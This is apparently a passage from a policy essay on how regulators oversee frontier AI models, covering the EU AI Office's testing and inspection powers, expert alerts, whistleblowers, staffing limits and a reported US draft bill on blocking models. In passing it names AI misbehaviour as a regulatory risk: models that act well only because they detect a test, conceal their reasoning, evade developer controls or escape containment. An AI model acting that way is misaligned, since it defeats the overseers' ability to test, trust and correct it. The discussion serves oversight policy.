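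These powers partly answer the objection that inspectors depend on companies for access. But a company's engineers will still understand its systems better than visiting officials, and officials can't ask for a record they don't know exists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to help, but it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but may rule out some of the people with the most relevant experience.

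Testing can also miss a danger if a model behaves well only because it has detected the test. The AI Office may have no right to test a model that a company never releases, if the research exemption covers it. So far, the Commission hasn't announced any test under these powers, though the EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing leading models.

### Experts and employees

The AI Act's Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model without waiting for anyone to suffer harm. Its members could notice, for example, that a new model makes it easier to design a biological weapon, a danger that few ordinary users would discover.

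The Commission planned to rely on these alerts for a year from August 2025, while it lacked full enforcement powers, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it announced the panel's members only on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, European Commission, 2026), so for ten of those twelve months there was no panel to send an alert. No alert has become public since then.

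Experts can also be wrong. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed disagreed especially sharply about dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues its own goals, so a regulator that relied on a single expert ranking could waste most of its effort. Spreading the work over several serious risks and choosing a small share of checks at random would be safer. Random checks would sometimes find problems that no expert had predicted, and would gradually show whether the ranking was accurate.

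Employees can report dangers that are hidden from outside experts. The AI Office accepts anonymous reports from people who work with AI companies, and SB 53 protects some whistleblowers in California. However, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects and weakened other safeguards. Employees who aren't sure the law covers them have a good reason not to report.

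The AI Office keeps whistleblower reports confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its reporting channel has produced anything useful. Several current and former AI company employees have raised concerns publicly or with journalists, and some may also have gone to officials. But if staff generally find it easier or safer to talk to a reporter, even inside information will reach regulators through the news.

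### What 40 people can do

Most of the 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. They are therefore well suited to investigating escaped agents and stolen models, but they may need outside help investigating biological weapons risks.

Suppose a unit of the AI Office has 40 people who each work 220 days a year, and they spend half of their combined 8,800 days on incident reports, correspondence and legal cases. That leaves 4,400 days for testing. If a thorough test of a model takes five people eight weeks, or 200 working days, the unit could do 22 tests a year. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the AI Office could examine each leading developer once or twice a year. It couldn't test every new model, especially if it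 also had to respond to each scandal.

Cost is a real objection to routine checks. An OSHA inspection cost about $3,400, and researchers could count the injuries it prevented. Testing an AI model would cost far more, and nobody could count the disasters the test prevented. The 35-fold return on OSHA's inspections is therefore not evidence of the return the AI Office would get.

The AI Office has so few people that it would benefit from a published rule for choosing cases, but it doesn't appear to have published one. A rule would help most with dangers that officials already know about but feel no pressure to address. It could rank models by their abilities, their number of users, the developer's record of containing its models, and how much a check would probably change. Officials could then point to the rule when a journalist asks why they aren't pursuing the latest scandal.

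Companies might try to exploit a published rule, so the authority can keep its list of targets secret. OSHA's directives set out which injury rates would put a workplace on its list, but employers learned they were on it only when an inspector arrived.

The more serious danger is a rule that rewards the wrong thing. Conversable Economist describes how the US tax authority audits many low-income people because their mistakes are easy to prove, although auditing the rich could bring in much more money. If the AI Office judged itself by the number of cases it completed, it would have a similar incentive to pursue missing documents and neglect hard questions about containment.

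### When may a government block a model?

Finding a danger does little good if the authority can't act on it in time. In the EU, the Commission can order urgent measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do this, it needs initial evidence that the company has broken the AI Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to people's health or safety. It has not announced any such order. A fine takes longer, because the company first gets at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

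American lawmakers are still arguing over when the government should be able to block an AI model. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model.

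In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July. Both bills require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, but Anthropic's would let the evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price.

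Anthropic's draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same, but the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

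Anthropic called the draft's proposals "sensible policies", though it later promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, which would give officials information they now lack.

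There is also a good argument for involving a court, because a judge could have asked for evidence before officials forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June. But the hearing in Anthropic's draft favors the developer. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that it would not have to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

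The draft's biggest weakness for hidden risks is that it requires a risk to be "imminent." A model that conceals its reasoning during tests may be very dangerous, yet officials might be unable to say what disaster it would cause or when. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. A law could instead let the Commerce Department block a release for a few days on its own authority and require a court's approval for a longer block. Officials would then have time to examine a model before its release became irreversible, and the court's review would protect companies against arbitrary orders.
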